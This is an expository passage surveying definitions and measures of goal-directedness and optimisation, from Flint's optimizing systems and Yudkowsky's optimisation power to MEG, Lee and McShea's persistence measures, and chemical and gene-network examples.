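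Dualistic systems often withstand disturbances to the material better than disturbances to the worker. The robot can retrieve a vase that someone has moved, but one wrong bit in its code may stop it. This difference isn't a reliable way to identify the worker, though. As a commenter on Flint's essay pointed out, engineers could build an AI system that keeps running after losing a server, and it would still be the worker.

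*Retargetability* is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a new target set and leave it just as robust. Changing a few bits of the robot's memory can make it move the vase somewhere else. Giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells, and redirecting a ball would require reshaping the valley.

Being easy to retarget doesn't show that a system regulates anything, so it isn't the missing difference between a thermostat and a ball. A small turn of the dial retargets a thermostat, but a power knob could do the same for the constantly heated room. Turning the knob so that the heater adds 5 degrees per step instead of 4 would raise the temperature at which the room settles from 30 to 35.

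### Converting between target sets and objective functions

If an objective is 1 on a target set G of finished houses and 0 elsewhere, a nearly finished house scores the same as a pile of bricks. To represent progress, the describer must add information that G alone doesn't provide, such as a distance from G or the number of steps the system will take to reach G, which depends on the dynamics rule.

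In the other direction, a threshold c turns an objective function into the target set

G_c = {x : U(x) ≥ c}.

This discards all differences among the states above c and among those below it, and the choice of c can determine whether a system counts as goal-directed. The thermostat-controlled room, with U = −(T − 20)², ends up alternating between two temperatures. Both are inside the target set for c = −4 but just outside the set for c = −1, which runs from 19 to 21 degrees.

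The target sets G_c for all thresholds c together determine the objective function, because U(x) is the highest c for which x is in G_c. An objective function is in effect a collection of nested target sets, each containing the sets for higher thresholds. A goal with no end point, such as making money in one of Flint's examples, requires all of these sets.

In comments on Flint's essay, the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that robustly tends to increase. Flint worried that this would be open to the triviality objection. Another commenter replied that target sets are open to it too, because one can always declare that the states a system ended up in were its targets. Flint answered that most systems don't return to any small set of states after a push, a defence that depends on what "small" means.

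### Small by what measure?

In a finite state space, one can measure the size of a target set by counting its states. Counting doesn't work for temperatures, because there are as many real numbers between 18 and 22 as between −50 and 50. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises this problem for square-root programs and argues for comparing probabilities instead. If a system was likely to end up in the target set anyway, getting there takes no optimisation, however few states the set contains.

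Measuring the size of the target set requires a probability distribution, which Flint's definition doesn't supply. The thermostat-controlled room spends nearly all its time between 18 and 22 degrees, so probabilities based on its own long-run behaviour would make its target set almost as large as the whole space. Whoever describes the system has to choose a comparison to base the probabilities on, such as how the room would behave without a thermostat.

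Counting can also mislead in a finite space. One commenter on Flint's essay imagined adding dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Suppose a machine has 20 useless switches that always spring back to "off". All 2²⁰ possible settings of the switches lead to the same setting, so adding them makes the target set about a million times smaller relative to the basin, even though the machine is no better at its job.

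### Answers and bottle caps

In Flint's definition, the target set lies inside the basin. The square-root program meets this condition because 1.414 is itself a possible estimate. In a comment, John Wentworth described a program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a function. Given x² − 6x + 11, it differentiates, solves 2x − 6 = 0 and outputs 3. This program solves an optimisation problem, but it starts with a function and ends with an answer, so its final states are not among its starting states.

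Another commenter proposed letting the basin include every possible content of the output register. The starting states then include one where the register already holds the answer, 3, and the program overwrites any other content. But Wentworth objected that every deterministic program with an output would then be an optimiser, including one that always prints 3.

Adding the input to the state helps distinguish the two programs. The target set is now every pair of a function and its lowest point. If someone changes the function to x² − 8x + 11, the first program outputs 4, which is correct, but the second still prints 3. However, an adding machine also reaches a target set, which is every sum paired with its correct answer. The definition therefore can't distinguish finding a lowest point from any other calculation unless someone specifies the target set in advance.

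The bottle cap was originally a counterexample to another definition. On that definition, a thing optimises an objective if the objective is much higher than it would be if the thing didn't exist or did something random. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan objects that a bottle cap would then be optimising for water staying in the bottle, an example he credits to Abram Demski. Filan's liver would also be optimising his bank balance, because he couldn't earn money without a liver.

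In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds that real optimisers can fail the same test. For example, if a thermostat has a backup that takes over when it breaks, removing the first thermostat would not change the room's temperature, even though the first thermostat is the one controlling it.

Flint avoids these problems by classifying whole systems. He excludes the capped bottle, as the recovery reading does, because its basin is no larger than its target set. One reader objected that Flint had chosen a small basin, but the dynamics determine the basin. The reader also imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. If a bottle with this cap were in a sealed room, all the water vapour would eventually collect in the bottle, and the whole system would qualify.

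### Where the lost information goes

No material could act as a one-way cap unaided, because it would let a gas compress itself, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that does something similar by controlling a door between two chambers of gas. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) uses this demon to explain how goal-seeking can appear when an observer ignores some variables. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, so all the gas ends up on the left, wherever it started, and appears to have the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to register where each molecule comes from, so its memory gradually fills with a record of the starting positions.

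A model with one molecule and one memory slot shows why this matters. Each can be in state L or R, and the rule swaps them:

(molecule, memory) → (memory, molecule).

If the memory starts at L, the molecule ends at L whichever side it started on. Someone tracking only the molecule sees two states become one. In the full state space of molecule and memory, (L, L) and (R, L) become (L, L) and (L, R), which are still distinct. If something then disturbs the molecule, the demon needs a fresh memory slot set to L to bring it back reliably. Samengo argues that any system that keeps reaching its goal needs a supply of order and a way to remove disorder. An animal, for example, takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat.

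Closed mechanical systems resemble the swap because they conserve volume in their full state space, so a large set of starting states can't shrink into a small target set. This is a problem for Flint, who wants the system to be physically closed. He acknowledges that a sealed chamber would eventually run down, and suggests either assuming an external power source or judging the system only up to some time. Only the power source helps, because it makes the system no longer closed, whereas a closed system conserves volume from the first moment. Thomas Kwa added in a comment that the system also needs somewhere to put its disorder. If it shrinks the set of possible states by a factor of 2ᵏ, it must pass at least k bits to its surroundings.

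An attractor in a mechanical system therefore appears only if the description omits the surroundings or microscopic detail. What the description includes can change whether a system counts as goal-directed. For example, heat spreads along a metal bar until the temperature is even. If each state is a temperature profile, the bar moves toward a tiny target set. But if each state specifies the position and motion of every atom, the bar moves toward the most common kind of state, because nearly all states with that total energy are evenly warm. Flint counts states in the second way when he says that the universe, as it runs down, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

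Counting in this way would also exclude the ball in a bowl. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment that a given amount of energy can warm a ball and its surroundings in vastly more ways than it can move the ball. But this doesn't solve the equilibrium problem, because it would exclude the builders too. They turn food into heat, so their closed chamber also moves towards more common states.

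Samengo concludes that observers construct purposeful agents by drawing a system's boundary so that entropy decreases inside it. On this view, a plant grows because people count what appears each spring as the plant and ignore the dirt it leaves behind each autumn. But choosing the variables doesn't give an observer complete control over the result, since no choice makes a frictionless pendulum settle.

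Goals are also almost everywhere under Samengo's test, since any subsystem whose entropy falls has one, including the unheated room. Samengo accepts that people don't attribute purposes to all such systems, and suggests that they attribute them when the source of order is hidden or takes too much effort to represent. If the demon worked only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" would predict badly at weekends, and an observer might do better to include the demon.

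### A world with every state known

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar apply Flint's ideas to a world where the state space can include everything. John Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Unlike the laws of mechanics, this rule can take two different states to the same next state. For example, an empty grid and a grid with one live cell are both followed by an empty grid. Attractors can therefore exist even in the full state space.

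If the state includes the whole world, perturbations can't come from outside it. Krakovna and Kumar therefore vary the starting board. They take a finite pattern p and paste it into a context c, which is another board, replacing whatever was in p's place and in a one-cell border around it. Write c(p) for the result. The pattern is *robust* for a target set G within a set of contexts C if

for every c in C, fⁿ(c(p)) is in G for some n.

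A context can include a moving pattern that will hit p a hundred steps later, which has the same effect as a perturbation. This condition is weaker than the recovery reading because the board only has to reach G once. Krakovna and Kumar also define a stronger version in which the board must stay in G.

| Flint's example | Game of Life counterpart | What it does | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
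| Bottle cap | Block, a two-by-two square | Stays as it is | No |
| Satellite | Glider, a small moving pattern | Doesn't return to its old path after a deflection | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders arriving from a suitable direction and is left alone on the board | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would move around consuming other patterns | Yes |

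Some patterns are also retargetable. Rotating a glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can change its result. Krakovna and Kumar suggest that this may conflict with robustness, because something already on the board could also change the input.

The difference between the block and the eater is less clear than the table suggests. If one of the block's four cells dies, the other three each have two live neighbours and survive. The missing cell has three live neighbours, so it comes back at the next step. At least five starting states therefore lead to the block on an otherwise empty board. The block is less robust to extra live cells next to it.

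Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again if someone adds a few cells that can't survive. They withdrew this claim when they realised that any finite pattern is robust in the same way when such cells are added to the empty space around it. For example, a block with a lone cell far away soon becomes just a block, so it too moves from a larger set of boards to a smaller one.

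Ranking the eater above the block requires showing that the eater copes with a larger set of contexts. Krakovna and Kumar consider several measures of a set's size, including the number of boards in it, the number of live cells and the length of the shortest program that describes it, but don't find a clearly correct one. Counting boards can't separate the two patterns, because a lone cell can be in infinitely many places around a block, and a glider can start at infinitely many distances from an eater.

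## How can the degree of goal-directedness be measured?

Ranking systems by goal-directedness, such as an eater above a block or a thermostat above a ball, requires a number rather than a yes or no. Researchers have based such numbers on the outcome a system reaches, the path it takes, or how well a goal predicts its choices. Most of these calculations require someone to specify a goal first.

### Counting the states that are at least as good

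The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. One counts the states that rank at least as high as the state x that the system reached, and divides by the number of all states. The *optimisation power* is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share:

OP(x) = −log₂(number of states y with U(y) ≥ U(x) / number of states in X).

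Reaching the second best of eight states scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and each additional bit halves the share of states that are at least as good as the one reached. The score depends only on how U ranks the states, so changing the units of U doesn't affect it.

For the heated room, let the states be whole degrees from 0 to 40. With the thermostat working, the room ends up alternating between 19 and 21 degrees. Three of the 41 states (19, 20 and 21) are within one degree of 20, so the thermostat scores log₂(41/3) = 3.8 bits. The unheated room settles at 10 degrees, the single best state under its own objective, so it scores log₂(41) = 5.4 bits.

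The unheated room therefore scores higher as an optimiser than the thermostat, and a finer thermometer widens the gap. In tenths of a degree, there are 401 states, of which 23 are at least as good as the thermostat's 18.9 and 21.1. The thermostat scores 4.1 bits and the unheated room 8.6. As the scale gets finer still, the thermostat's score levels off at about 4.2 bits, while the unheated room's grows without limit.

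The triviality objection applies here too. If 30 tosses of a coin produce a random-looking string, anyone who ranks that string above all the others can credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's answer is a complexity penalty. Under this penalty, we don't need to attribute a goal even to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is already a short description.

### Taking the controller away

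The unheated room earned its 5.4 bits because the count treats every temperature as equally likely. Yudkowsky meant the comparison to be with what would happen if nothing were optimising, and counting states is only a crude stand-in for that. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) writes the baseline in explicitly, as a probability distribution p over outcomes:

OP(x) = −log₂ p(all states y with U(y) ≥ U(x)).

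A score of 2 bits now means that the system had a one in four chance of doing this well by default.

The obvious baseline for a thermostat is the same room without it. The unheated room has no controller to remove, so it is its own baseline. It reaches the outside temperature with probability 1 under that baseline, so it scores −log₂(1) = 0. The room with the thermostat now correctly ranks higher, but its score depends heavily on what replaces the thermostat in the baseline.

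| Baseline on a 10-degree day | Chance of 19 to 21 degrees | Thermostat's score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every whole degree from 0 to 40 equally likely | 3/41 | 3.8 |
| Heater disconnected | 0 | infinite |
| Heater disconnected, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody warms the room to 20 some other way | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| Heater running at a random constant power, from 0 to 4 degrees per step | 0.15 | 2.7 |
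| Backup thermostat takes over | 1 | 0 |

The 0.15 comes from the room's dynamics rule. If a heater adds h degrees at every step, the room settles at 10 + 5h degrees, so with a random h the settled temperature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30. Temperatures from 18.5 to 21.5 round to 19, 20 or 21, and they cover 3 of those 20 degrees, or 0.15 of the range.

To choose a baseline, one must first decide which part of the system is the controller. That decision is easy for a thermostat, but for a ball in a bowl one could remove the bowl, flatten it, or say that there is nothing to remove. The method therefore can't identify controllers and can only measure what a known controller achieves.

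The formula also assumes a known default distribution, p, which describes what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that working out this distribution was more or less the entire problem. Getting a taco takes less optimisation in Berkeley than in a desert, but the formula reflects this only if p accounts for the difference. An experimenter could estimate p for a thermostat by recording the room's temperature over many runs without it, but would still have to decide what to leave in its place.

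The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits of optimisation power, though it is no harder. Because optimisation power measures the result, a system in a helpful environment can score highly with very little skill.

A high score also doesn't show that an optimiser is probably at work. A score of ten bits means that an outcome at least this good had a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without an optimiser. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser being present.

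A further weakness is that a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers weighting each outcome by its utility above the worst outcome, then basing the score on the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This makes the score depend on the worst outcome even if it can't happen. For example, if two equally likely outcomes are worth 1 and 0, reaching the better one scores 0 bits, because it supplies the whole default total. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of occurring raises the score to almost 1 bit.

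### Counting moves towards the goal

Optimisation power depends only on where a system ends up, so a direct route and a long detour to the same place get the same score. Biologists who study movement usually have data on the whole path. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) used paths to measure persistence and plasticity, the two traditional marks of goal-directed behaviour.

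To measure persistence, one watches N moves and counts the number G that bring the system closer to its goal. Let R be the probability that a randomly moving system would have made such a move from the same places. Then

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

P is 1 if every move is good and 0 if the system does no better than chance. On an open line R is ½, so P = 2G/N − 1. Walls and corners change R, because they limit where a random mover can go. The experimenter doesn't have to disturb the system, because P already measures which way the system moves from each place.

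To measure plasticity, one plots the length of each path to the goal against the starting distance and fits a straight line with slope S. Then

Q = 1/S.

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. Lee and McShea measured more than whether a system reaches its goal, because on an open line or plane even a random walk eventually reaches it.

The animal that steps towards its food with probability 0.6 has a persistence of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. It gains an average of 0.2 metres per step, so from d metres away it needs an average of 5d steps. With average path lengths, S is 5 and Q is also 0.2. Persistence and Q always agree when a system moves along a line in equal steps with a constant bias.

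Persistence and plasticity can differ when the size or direction of the steps varies. Lee and McShea imagine a person who zigzags, gaining a little ground on nearly every move, and so has high persistence and low plasticity. Another person mostly drifts about but makes rare bursts straight towards the goal, and so has low persistence and high plasticity. Ignoring step size can also mislead. An animal that takes nine one-metre steps towards its food and then jumps 20 metres back has a persistence of 0.8, although it loses an average of 1.1 metres per move. Lee and McShea suggest that a later version could weight moves by how good they are.

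Lee and McShea tried the measures on the bacterium *E. coli* and on one person. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of a chemical that attracts them, and the researchers checked every half second whether each one had moved up the gradient. The person ran a finger along grid lines on a metal plate, searching by touch for a heat source hidden underneath, and did this 40 times with the source in different places.

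| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | about 0.04 along most of the channel | 0.39 to 0.48 between 1 and 4 grid units from the source, 0.09 to 0.26 between 4 and 12 |
| Plasticity | 0.71 and 0.50, for two different finish lines | 0.18 |

In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Between one and two units from the heat source, 89 of the person's 136 moves (65%) were good, compared with 38% expected from a random mover. The person's persistence there was therefore (0.65 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.44. On average, the person first felt the heat from 3.9 units away, and persistence was markedly higher within that range. Persistence was still above zero farther out, partly because the person could see the edges of the plate and avoided them.

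Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They don't use the numbers to rank bacteria against people, because the two tasks are too different.

The evidence for degrees is good, but the evidence for independence is weaker than the table suggests. The bacterial plasticity figures cover only cells that reached the finish line during filming. Cells on long, wandering paths were more likely to be excluded, especially if they started far away, and excluding them would lower the slope and raise Q. Lee and McShea mention this selection but doubt that it biased the slope. For the person, they measured starting distances in a straight line but path lengths in grid steps. The shortest route to a source three units across and four up takes seven steps, but the straight-line distance is five, so even a perfect searcher would usually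 have scored below 1.

Both measures are for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Lee and McShea say that the values can't be used to decide whether a system is goal-directed. The unheated room shows why, since it scores 1 on both measures. The thermostat-controlled room has a persistence of 0 once it has settled into its alternation, because it then gets closer to 20 degrees only on every other step.

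### Predicting choices from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Under its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a system is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that modelling it as a noisy maximiser of U predicts its choices better than guessing uniformly at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose it goes the right way 80% of the time. A perfect maximiser would be a poor model of this mouse, because it would give the mouse's mistakes a probability of zero. MacDermott and colleagues instead use a model that chooses each action with probability proportional to

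exp(β × expected U of that action).

At β = 0 the model's choices are random, and they approach perfect choice as β increases. The model is the most random of all policies with the same expected utility, so using it requires no assumptions about the mouse except its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

With two actions, changing β just changes the probability q that the model gives to the better one. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual choices is

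0.8 log₂ q + 0.2 log₂(1 − q).

This is highest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so the best q is 0.8. Uniform chance scores log₂ ½ = −1, and MEG is the difference:

MEG = 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits,

where H(0.8) = 0.72 is the entropy of an 80–20 choice. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19, which is the same quantity in other units. A mouse that always goes the right way scores 1 bit, and one that does so 60% of the time scores only 0.03.

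The general formula adds up the same comparison over all of a system's decisions. For a policy π,

MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π[Σ (log q(D | what D depends on) − log(1/|D|))].

The sum runs over the decisions D, and |D| is the number of actions available at each. The model q ranges over the policies that are most random at each attainable level of expected utility, and the expectation is over what happens when the system follows π. In a sequence of decisions, the β that predicts best is the one at which the noisy maximiser has the same average utility as the real system.

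β can be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. They note that one could give a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

They prove several properties of the measure.

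- Replacing U with aU + b, where a is not zero, leaves MEG unchanged, because β adjusts to cancel the change of scale.
- MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy that is the only best one, or the only worst one, scores the maximum.
- If a system's decisions can't affect U, MEG is 0. All policies then earn the same utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one.
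- If decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, MEG for the earlier outcome is at least as high. A squirrel that can influence next winter's meals only through this autumn's hoard is at least as goal-directed towards the hoard.

If U is unknown, one can take the highest MEG over a class of objectives. MacDermott and colleagues define these objectives on outcomes and exclude the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy could get the maximum score.

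MEG does distinguish the room with the thermostat from the unheated one. We can treat the heater's switch as a decision between on and off, and define U as minus the squared difference between the temperature at the next step and 20 degrees. On a 10-degree day, the thermostat always makes the better choice by switching the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, so it scores the full 1 bit per decision. The unheated room scores 0 because it has no decision that affects its temperature.

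But the constantly heated room, whose switch is stuck on, also scores 1 bit for the goal of 30 degrees. At any temperature up to 30, leaving the heater on brings the room closer to 30 than turning it off would. The score is this high because MEG compares the goal only with pure chance, which any regular behaviour beats. Orseau and colleagues' comparison with simple mechanical rules would handle this case better because "always on" is about as simple as a rule can be. A change in the weather would also expose the stuck switch, as with Heylighen's energy condition.

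### Gridworld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff, and wind often pushes the agent up one square. It gets a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

One experiment varied the agent's competence by making it act at random with probability ε. The experiment measured MEG both for the true reward and for the best objective that a small neural network could find.

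| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best objective found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As expected, both scores fell almost to zero as the behaviour became random. In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best objective found |
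|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets larger, the score for the true reward falls by about half, with a small rise at the end, because a larger goal is easier to hit and hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the network's objective stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, just as it would if only those squares counted. With a one-square goal, the network's objective predicted the agent's behavior slightly worse than the true reward did. The search can get stuck on an objective that isn't the best, so its result is only a lower bound.

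An optimal agent scores 37.8 for the one-square goal, but one that acts at random a tenth of the time scores 2.4. Most people would not conclude that the second agent had almost stopped pursuing the goal. Its score is probably so low because MEG models errors as those of a noisy maximiser, which rarely makes serious mistakes. This agent is as likely to act at random beside the cliff as anywhere else, so no value of β fits it well. MEG therefore measures how closely a system's mistakes resemble the model's, as well as how strongly it pursues the goal.

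MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG is also fragile because it depends on the situations a system actually encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore lead to different parts of the grid and get very different scores.

### Is any such measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their objections to MEG are technical. If the mouse's grid contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They worry that any agent would then count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

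MEG gives all three cases a score of 0, provided that U depends only on the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but object that 0 is also the highest score available in these cases, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. The tie seems right, though, because behaviour that makes no difference to an outcome is no evidence of aiming at it. The more serious problem is that a mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there gets the same score as one that doesn't care. Optimisation power is also 0 whatever the mouse does, because all outcomes are equally good. Persistence can't be calculated, because the formula needs a location for the goal.

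They also complain more generally that the definition confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They see a possible remedy in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), which compares a system's performance with the best that its own abilities would allow. Random behaviour scores 0 and full use of those abilities scores 1. Suppose the mouse's nose is right 80% of the time and the mouse always follows it. The mouse finds the cheese only 80% of the time, but it scores 1 because it couldn't have done better. MEG can also give the mouse the maximum score if the model includes the smell. The mouse scores 0.28 bits relative to the cheese's position, but 1 bit relative to what it smells, because it always makes the better choice given the smell.

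The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. If all the cheese in the experiment is cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the mouse's choices equally well and have the same MEG. The objection also applies to the other measures. A mouse heading for the cheese is just as persistent in heading for the plate under it. The thermostat's score falls from 3.8 bits to log₂(41/5) = 3.0 bits if its goal is taken to be any temperature between 18 and 22 degrees.

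An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering brie as well as cheddar. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal completely, but only if the experimenter observes everything and can design new environments, and the agent maximises its utility perfectly in all of them. Real systems are unlikely to meet these conditions, so some ambiguity will usually remain.

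Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If each mouse's decision depends on the other's, the diagram of causes contains a loop, and the probabilities used to calculate MEG can't be multiplied in the usual way. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. If the mice respond to each other's previous moves, the loop disappears, and an observer who wants to score one mouse can treat the other's policy as part of its environment. Interaction is at least as much of a problem for Lee and McShea's measures, because they assume that every path is independent of the rest. Optimisation power needs no diagram, but its baseline requires knowing what the second mouse would have done without the first.

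Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals are not encoded in the weights. The weights determine how a network performs on each task, and running it on both would show which one it had learned, so the weights must contain the information even though these classifiers couldn't extract it.

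They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes only the fit between a system and the framework used to model it, much as Abel and colleagues concluded that agency depends on a reference frame. They want researchers to keep the measures but state the assumptions behind them, and to spend more effort watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in multi-agent simulations.

How much this conclusion undermines a measure depends on what people use it for. Optimisation power, persistence and MEG for a known U are all relative to a goal that someone has already chosen. Once people agree on the goal, the states and the baseline, they will get the same result if they calculate correctly. The conclusion is a much bigger problem for the version of MEG that searches for the best objective, because that version is supposed to reveal what the system is aiming at, but it can only return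 one of the objectives that someone thought to include.

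## Do living systems fit the definition?

Unlike a thermostat, a living system has no dial to suggest which objective to test, so biologists have to propose one. The objective they propose depends on the scale at which they describe the system.

| Level | State | Objective | Dynamics rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical network | Amount of each kind of molecule | Closeness to a steady mixture | Reaction rates |
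| Gene network | Amount or activity of each gene product | Closeness to an end state | Differential equations fitted to a cell's chemistry |
| Simulated organism | Value of every cell on a grid | Likeness to the organism's usual form | One update rule for all cells |
| Evolving population | Share of each type | Average fitness | Each type's share grows if its fitness is above average |

### Chemical networks

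*Chemical organisation theory* studies which kinds of molecule can persist together while reactions keep using them up. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen use it to look for goals in systems much simpler than cells. A set of molecules is *closed* if reactions among its members produce only members of the set. It is *self-maintaining* if all those reactions can run together at rates that replace each member at least as fast as they use it up. A set with both properties is an *organisation*.

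A system needs more than a cycle of reactions to maintain itself. Suppose two molecules of type a combine into one of type b, and each b turns back into one a. Both types keep reappearing, but every round halves the number of molecules.

The theory's central theorem is that the molecules present in any steady state form an organisation. The set must be closed, because otherwise a new kind of molecule would appear and change the state. It must also be self-maintaining, or the amount of some member would fall.

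A small network of reactions illustrates recovery at this level. Let a, b and x be the amounts of three molecules, and suppose each reaction's rate is proportional to the product of the amounts of its ingredients.

- a turns into b, at rate 2a.
- b turns into a, at rate b.
- b produces x and survives, at rate b.
- a destroys x and survives, at rate ax.

The dynamics rule is then

da/dt = b − 2a, db/dt = 2a − b, dx/dt = b − ax.

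If all four reactions happen equally often, they replace exactly what they use, so the three molecules form an organisation. The amounts of a and b settle when b is twice a, and x then settles at b/a = 2.

Suppose the network is at rest with a = 1, b = 2 and x = 2, and someone adds 3 units of a. The extra a destroys x, which falls to about 1.27. As some of the a turns into b, x returns to 2. With U = −(x − 2)², the network fits the definition under the recovery reading, because x returns to 2 from any start that includes some a or b, but not under the stepwise reading, because U falls while x is falling. The amounts of a and b don't return to their old values but settle at 2 and 4, which is the old ratio with twice the old total. Busseniers and colleagues show that further reactions supplying and removing a can make these amounts return too.

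This network resists changes in amounts but not in rates. If warming doubled the rate at which b produces x, x would settle at 4 instead of 2. The paper's simplest example has the same weakness. A molecule enters at a constant rate k₁ and decays at rate k₂ per unit, so

da/dt = k₁ − k₂a,

and a settles at k₁/k₂, a level that Busseniers and colleagues are willing to call a goal. With k₁ = 6 and k₂ = 0.2, this is the continuous-time version of the constantly heated room, which settled at 30 degrees. Anyone who thinks that the room has no goal should think the same of the molecule.

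Being an organisation doesn't guarantee recovery either. Suppose a molecule a copies itself with the help of a catalyst c, and also decays, so that da/dt = (c − 1)a. The two molecules form an organisation because copying can balance decay, but they balance only when c is exactly 1. If c drops by 1%, a shrinks towards zero, and if c rises by 1%, a grows without limit.

Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, the main page of CLEA's project, nevertheless describes all organisations as "goal-directed at self-maintenance" from the moment they exist, and treats resilience as the observable sign of this. The recovery reading makes resilience part of the definition, so the catalyst network doesn't qualify. In CLEA's simulations, organisations form spontaneously once a reaction network is large and complex enough, though the researchers don't yet know the thresholds. Resilient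 organisations may be much rarer, and if so, far fewer natural systems would count as goal-directed on the recovery reading.

### Gene networks

Biologists have published hundreds of mathematical models of how the genes and proteins in a cell switch one another on and off. In *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks*, Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2025) asked which end states such networks can reach and how reliably they reach them. They used 30 models, including some of proteins and metabolism, and followed two molecules at a time, which gave 432 systems. They defined a "goal" as a steady state that a system "expends effort to reach despite interventions or barriers", without implying that the network is aware of what it is doing.

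Each run could start from amounts between a twentieth of the smallest value in the model's standard run and twenty times the largest. Many random starts lead to the same end state, so Etcheverry and colleagues used a *curiosity search*, a method from robotics. The program picks an end state to aim for, often outside the range of those it has already found. It then takes the earlier start whose outcome came closest to that target, alters it slightly and runs the model again. After 290 runs per system, this search had on average found a wider spread of end states than a random search found in 900.

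They then tested whether disturbances changed where the systems ended up. For each system they chose 45 varied trajectories and repeated each one with 54 disturbances. Some disturbances added random noise, some pushed the system suddenly to a different state, and some put up "walls" across its original path. The *sensitivity* of an end state is the average distance between the old end state and the new ones, divided by the extent of the original trajectory. Median sensitivity was fairly low across the 432 systems. A few networks followed long paths full of loops and detours and still arrived at the same place after several pushes.

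However, low sensitivity does not by itself show that a system has recovered. Suppose a network in which a and b turn into each other at equal rates starts with 10 units of a and none of b. It ends with 5 of each, a distance of about 7.1 from its starting point. If 0.71 units of a are added, a push of a tenth of that distance, it ends with 5.35 of each. Its sensitivity is only 0.07, even though it removed none of the extra material. The looping trajectories are better evidence of recovery, because those systems rejoined their original paths.

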